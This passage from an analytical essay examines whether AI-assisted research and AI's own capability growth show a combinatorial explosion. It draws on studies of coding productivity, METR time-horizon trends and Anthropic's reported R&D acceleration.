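Such reuse is the feedback in the TAP equation, but it also means that a false result can undermine every proof that uses it. The delay between one generation of results and the next stays long if mathematicians insist on understanding each result before they build on it, and shrinks if they let AI build on whatever passes a formal check.

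### Research questions without an automatic check

Few fields have an automatic checker like Lean, so Kirgis and colleagues asked scientists to grade AI agents' work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the agents, programs that work through many steps on their own, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results.

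The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They could run trials, so they seem to have fallen short in deciding which ones were worth running and what the results meant. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach unlike their own. Still, the contrast with the Erdős problems is informative, because those came with an exact statement of what would count as success.

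*Kosmos* (2025) reports better results from a system that also leaves the judging to people. Given a dataset and an objective, Kosmos alternates between analysing data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses for up to 12 hours. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The paper lists seven discoveries, of which three reproduced findings from manuscripts that the system had not seen during the run and four were new.

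Scientists who worked with the system's developers said that the number of valuable findings rose in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 tested. Each cycle can build on earlier findings, so in a combinatorial explosion later cycles should have yielded more. The steady yield fits a fixed number of trials per cycle with a constant success rate. But 20 cycles are too few to show a slow acceleration, and the evidence comes from the developers and their partners.

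### More code than releases

Software has the best data on each stage of production. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched records of AI use to the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent.

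The gains shrank at every later stage. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the extra coding led to 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one can hardly replace the other. A standard formula with this elasticity is

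output = [s · C^(−3) + (1 − s) · H^(−3)]^(−1/3),

where C is the part of the work that AI speeds up, H is the part that people still do, and s is the weight of the first part. For a rough illustration, let C rise from 1 to 2.8, which is the 180 per cent increase in coding, and keep H at 1. Output then rises by 30 per cent if s is about 0.57. With the same s, even an infinite amount of coding would raise output by only 33 per cent. On these figures, developers have already collected most of what faster coding alone can give them.

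The gap may be partly temporary. Quartz (2026) points out that developers may release code weeks or months after writing it, that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, and that the study leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

Reviewing is one likely bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers under a company's "2x" mandate and reached the conclusion in its title. Developers can get past this bottleneck by reviewing less, which lets more changes through but probably more mistakes too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) written with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from developers with little or no ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas without AI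 the pattern was the reverse.

The app figures suggest that users' limited time is a further constraint. New apps compete for the same users, who have only so many hours to spend on apps, and neither faster coding nor faster reviewing would change that.

### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

AI could also change which topics researchers study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans (Nature, 2026), is the largest study of this. They used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI among 41 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But as a group, AI papers covered about a 5 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work about 22 per cent less.

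Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data. Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences between the scientists who adopt it and those who don't, and most of the papers predate today's AI agents. The 5 per cent narrowing of topics is small compared with the difference in output, but it would still matter in a combinatorial model, because researchers who work on similar topics repeat one another more often and leave distant combinations untried.

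Programmers may instead be exploring more widely. Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Global diffusion and impact of generative AI*, trained a classifier to spot AI-written functions in 30 million code contributions by 170,000 developers. Developers who used AI seemed readier to move into new areas of programming, although nearly all of this benefit went to experienced developers. The two findings are compatible, since people can each explore more widely while all moving towards the same areas.

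It is too early to tell whether AI speeds up the search in mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. OpenAI's manuscripts span most broad areas of mathematics, so they show no narrowing by field. But the model worked on problems that people had already stated. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the right statements than to prove them. If AI makes well-posed problems easier to solve, mathematicians may give them more attention and give less to questions that nobody has yet formulated.

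### Can an algorithm find a new use for something?

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that nobody can list the uses of an object, such as Kauffman's screwdriver, in advance. They infer that algorithms cannot deal with uses that can't be listed in advance, whereas organisms can, because they act for their own purposes and take advantage of whatever serves them. They conclude that AI can't exploit new uses and that its present, algorithmic form will never lead to a true general intelligence.

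The argument is weakest where it infers a limit on algorithms from the lack of a complete list of uses. A program can find another use without such a list, just as Arthur and Polak's program found circuits that nobody had listed for it. It does need a way to produce candidates and test them.

Chatbots can already suggest candidate uses for objects. In 2023, the psychologists Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, though the best human ideas matched or beat them. This is weak evidence against Roli and colleagues, because some of the uses may have been in the chatbots' training data, and nobody tested whether the uses worked.

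Memory is a less plausible explanation for Astra's answer to a question that had been open since 1931. But mathematics is not a decisive test either, because a computer could in principle list every Lean proof in order of length, whereas Roli and colleagues are concerned with objects whose uses nobody has defined in a formal language. The proof does show that an algorithm can find valuable things in a space far too large to search item by item. Most of the adjacent possible in mathematics, chemistry and software is also too large to search that way.

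A better version of the argument concerns goals. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living things can set their own goals because, unlike algorithms, they build and maintain themselves. People supplied the goal in all the mathematical and scientific tests above, whether it was a conjecture, a research question or an objective for a dataset. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also did worst where the goal was least exact. This fits Jaeger's view, but a shortage of training on open-ended work would explain it equally well, and better models could overcome that shortage.

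Even if Jaeger is right, the effect on the pace of invention is limited. A person who wants to wedge a door open can ask a chatbot for suggestions and recognise a screwdriver as a good one. Because the chatbot generates the suggestions, the person only has to set the goal and judge them, so the search can speed up until the person runs out of time to judge more.

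## Does AI's own progress look like a combinatorial explosion?

If AI's abilities were exploding, their doubling times would keep shrinking. Better AI would also have to speed up the research that produces better AI. Shrinking doubling times alone could have an outside cause, such as a surge in spending.

### Do the doubling times keep shrinking?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit group. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

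These periods overlap, so the three figures do not describe successive stages. The estimate for the period since 2023 has an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no range for the one since 2024. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's earlier set gave 165 days for the period since 2023 and 109 days for the period since 2024.

Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, so it has not clearly kept shrinking. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

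METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does. But some of the fastest growth came afterwards. The January estimates put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The average doubling time fell from 5.7 months between the first two models to 3.7 months between the last two.

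The table extends these three points along two curves. On the exponential curve, the horizon keeps doubling every 3.7 months. On the explosive curve, each doubling takes 12 per cent less time than the one before, as the three points suggest, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2027.

| Date | Exponential | Explosive curve |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 9 hours | 11 hours |
| May 2026 | 16 hours | 24 hours |
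| August 2026 | 28 hours | 62 hours |
| November 2026 | 50 hours | 200 hours |

The curves differ by a factor of two only after both have passed 16 hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours with the January task set unreliable. Only 31 of the set's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for only five of those.

Below that limit, the measurements are too noisy to separate the curves. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, which fits both curves. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of about two months, or about five months when measured on tasks where the models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

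### Does the unit bend the curve?

Human working time may be a misleading scale for measuring AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A small improvement can therefore double a model's time horizon nearly four times across this range, so progress just after GPT-4 may look faster than it was. This cannot explain why the horizon kept growing quickly beyond 30 minutes.

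Errors in the human timings matter less. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that allowing for them changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grew with task length would change it, as might happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

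A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Whether growth counts as exponential then depends on the scale. This weakens any conclusion drawn from the shape of a single chart, including that no explosion is under way.

### A steady public index and a faster private one

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Since April 2024, the best score has risen at a roughly steady 15 points a year, about 90 per cent faster than before. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. It looks as if progress sped up once, whereas in an explosion it would keep speeding up.

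Internal data from Anthropic give a different picture. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of studying those data and interviewing staff. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

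The two indices disagree partly because the private data include unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could still show only a single jump with Claude Mythos, not a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. This is what one would expect if the pace were still rising, but a few models aren't enough to be sure.

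METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if the doubling is real, an explosion requires the pace to keep rising.

A single model can also jump far ahead of a trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a separate set of tasks to test what models can do without first writing out their reasoning. The research team had expected this kind of time horizon to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but in September 2026 they estimated that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and one jump does not establish a new rate of growth.

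### Computing power and money

AI could improve faster simply because companies spend more on it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The doubling time fell from about seven months to five and then four, which looks like the start of an explosion.

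Todd's explanation is much simpler. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate climbs and levels off near tenfold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. The sum of two steady exponentials can therefore have shrinking doubling times without any feedback. The same could happen on a chart of the best AI models if a faster-moving developer took the lead.

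METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Other explanations remain possible, such as better use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR thinks causes other than AI's help with research played a large part in late 2025.

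Spending also partly results from the progress it drives. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the computing power to build even better models. This loop could speed up progress even if AI did no research.

### How much of the research does AI do?

METR estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and this estimate is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),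 he argues that publishing the details could help others go faster.

Other measures of AI's contribution are more dramatic but less informative. Anthropic, using its own models as raters, estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. That growth has to level off because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, and Claude may lead a project without speeding it up. Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

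In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that its latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. A 12-fold gain on some tasks is also compatible with a twofold gain overall. If 55 per cent of the work became 12 times faster and the rest did not change, all the work together would take half as long. Even if AI finished that 55 per cent instantly, the overall gain would be only 2.2-fold. A further large speed-up would require AI to take over more of the remaining work.

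That work is likely to include the tasks that are hardest to check. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the standard charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. METR likewise finds that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

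Naam's evidence counts against an explosion at OpenAI during those months, but the period is short. Employees may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, so his findings and METR's can both be right.

### How strong the loop has to be

The measure of research productivity from Bloom and colleagues shows what separates a speed-up from an explosion. Let A be the level of AI technology, measured on a scale where percentage growth makes sense, and let E be research effort. If ideas get harder to find as A rises, then

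growth rate of A = E · A^(−β),

where β measures how quickly they get harder. Now suppose that AI adds to research effort, so that E grows as A^s. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(s − β). If s is greater than β, doubling times shrink and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if s is smaller, growth slows down.

Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for computer chips and 3 for the US economy. For chips, an explosion requires each doubling of A to raise research effort by more than 15 per cent. For the economy, each doubling must raise it more than eightfold. AI can therefore contribute a great deal to research without causing an explosion.

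METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. That suggests β is not very high now. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and says it is not confident in this conclusion.

### A TAP equation for language models

Marín (2025), in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, applies the TAP equation to AI directly, to explain why language models seem to gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. In simplified notation, the final equation is

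A(t+1) = A(t) + g · Σ αᵢ · C(V, i), where i runs from 1 to V.

Here A is the range of states open to the model, and V is the size of its vocabulary. The success rates αᵢ reflect the limits set by the model's design, training and context, and g stands for the levels of language from words to whole stories.

The sum in the original TAP equation runs over the growing stock of items, while in Marín's version it runs over the vocabulary, which developers fix when they build the model. A gain in one step therefore creates no new combinations for the next, which removes the feedback that makes the TAP equation explode. Unless g or the success rates rise, each step adds the same amount, so growth is linear.

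Marín's experiments do not test growth either. They compare three models of similar size on 270 school mathematics questions, divided into easy, medium and hard by their order in the dataset. Marín interprets changes in accuracy between these groups as phase transitions. Yet GPT-2 XL's best accuracy was 20 per cent and OPT's was about 9 per cent, both below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. In a second experiment, the "performance" score is a weighted combination of the limits that are supposed to explain it. These results are not evidence that language models' abilities follow the TAP equation.

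### What would M and alpha be for AI?

A more natural choice for M would be the number of techniques AI researchers can combine, such as network designs, training methods and ways of producing data. Alpha would be the chance that a given combination yields a useful new technique in a given period. Researchers could try to estimate M and alpha from papers or a company's records of experiments, but they would first have to decide what counts as a separate technique.

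Time horizons and benchmark scores cannot replace this count. An exponential time horizon means that the number of techniques, M, grows exponentially if the horizon is proportional to M, but only linearly if every ten new techniques double the horizon.

A constant alpha is also a poor fit, because it would change whenever AI let companies run more experiments or choose better ones.

The feedback at Anthropic also differs from that in the TAP equation, where a new item speeds up growth by serving as a part for later items. A new AI model speeds up research mainly by doing some of the work, much as an additional researcher would. This is closer to Kremer's loop between people and ideas, so AI progress could explode without confirming the TAP equation.

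### How much warning would there be?

A steady exponential does not rule out a later blow-up, as the two-scale model of Cortês and colleagues shows.

If their example ran on AI's timescale, with the item count doubling every four months, the growth rate would be only about 1 per cent above normal three months before the blow-up. Five weeks before, it would be about 10 per cent above normal, and METR's doubling time can shift by roughly that much when someone reanalyses the same data. The warning would be even shorter with more items and rarer successes.

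If only pairs can combine, the warning comes much earlier. The growth rate would be 10 per cent above normal about 14 months before the blow-up and twice normal four months before. If combinations of pairs explain why Anthropic's pace has doubled, and that pace tracks the growth rate of M, it should reach three times its old level in less than two months. If it stays near double for much longer, pairs were not the cause, but a sudden blow-up from larger combinations would still be possible.
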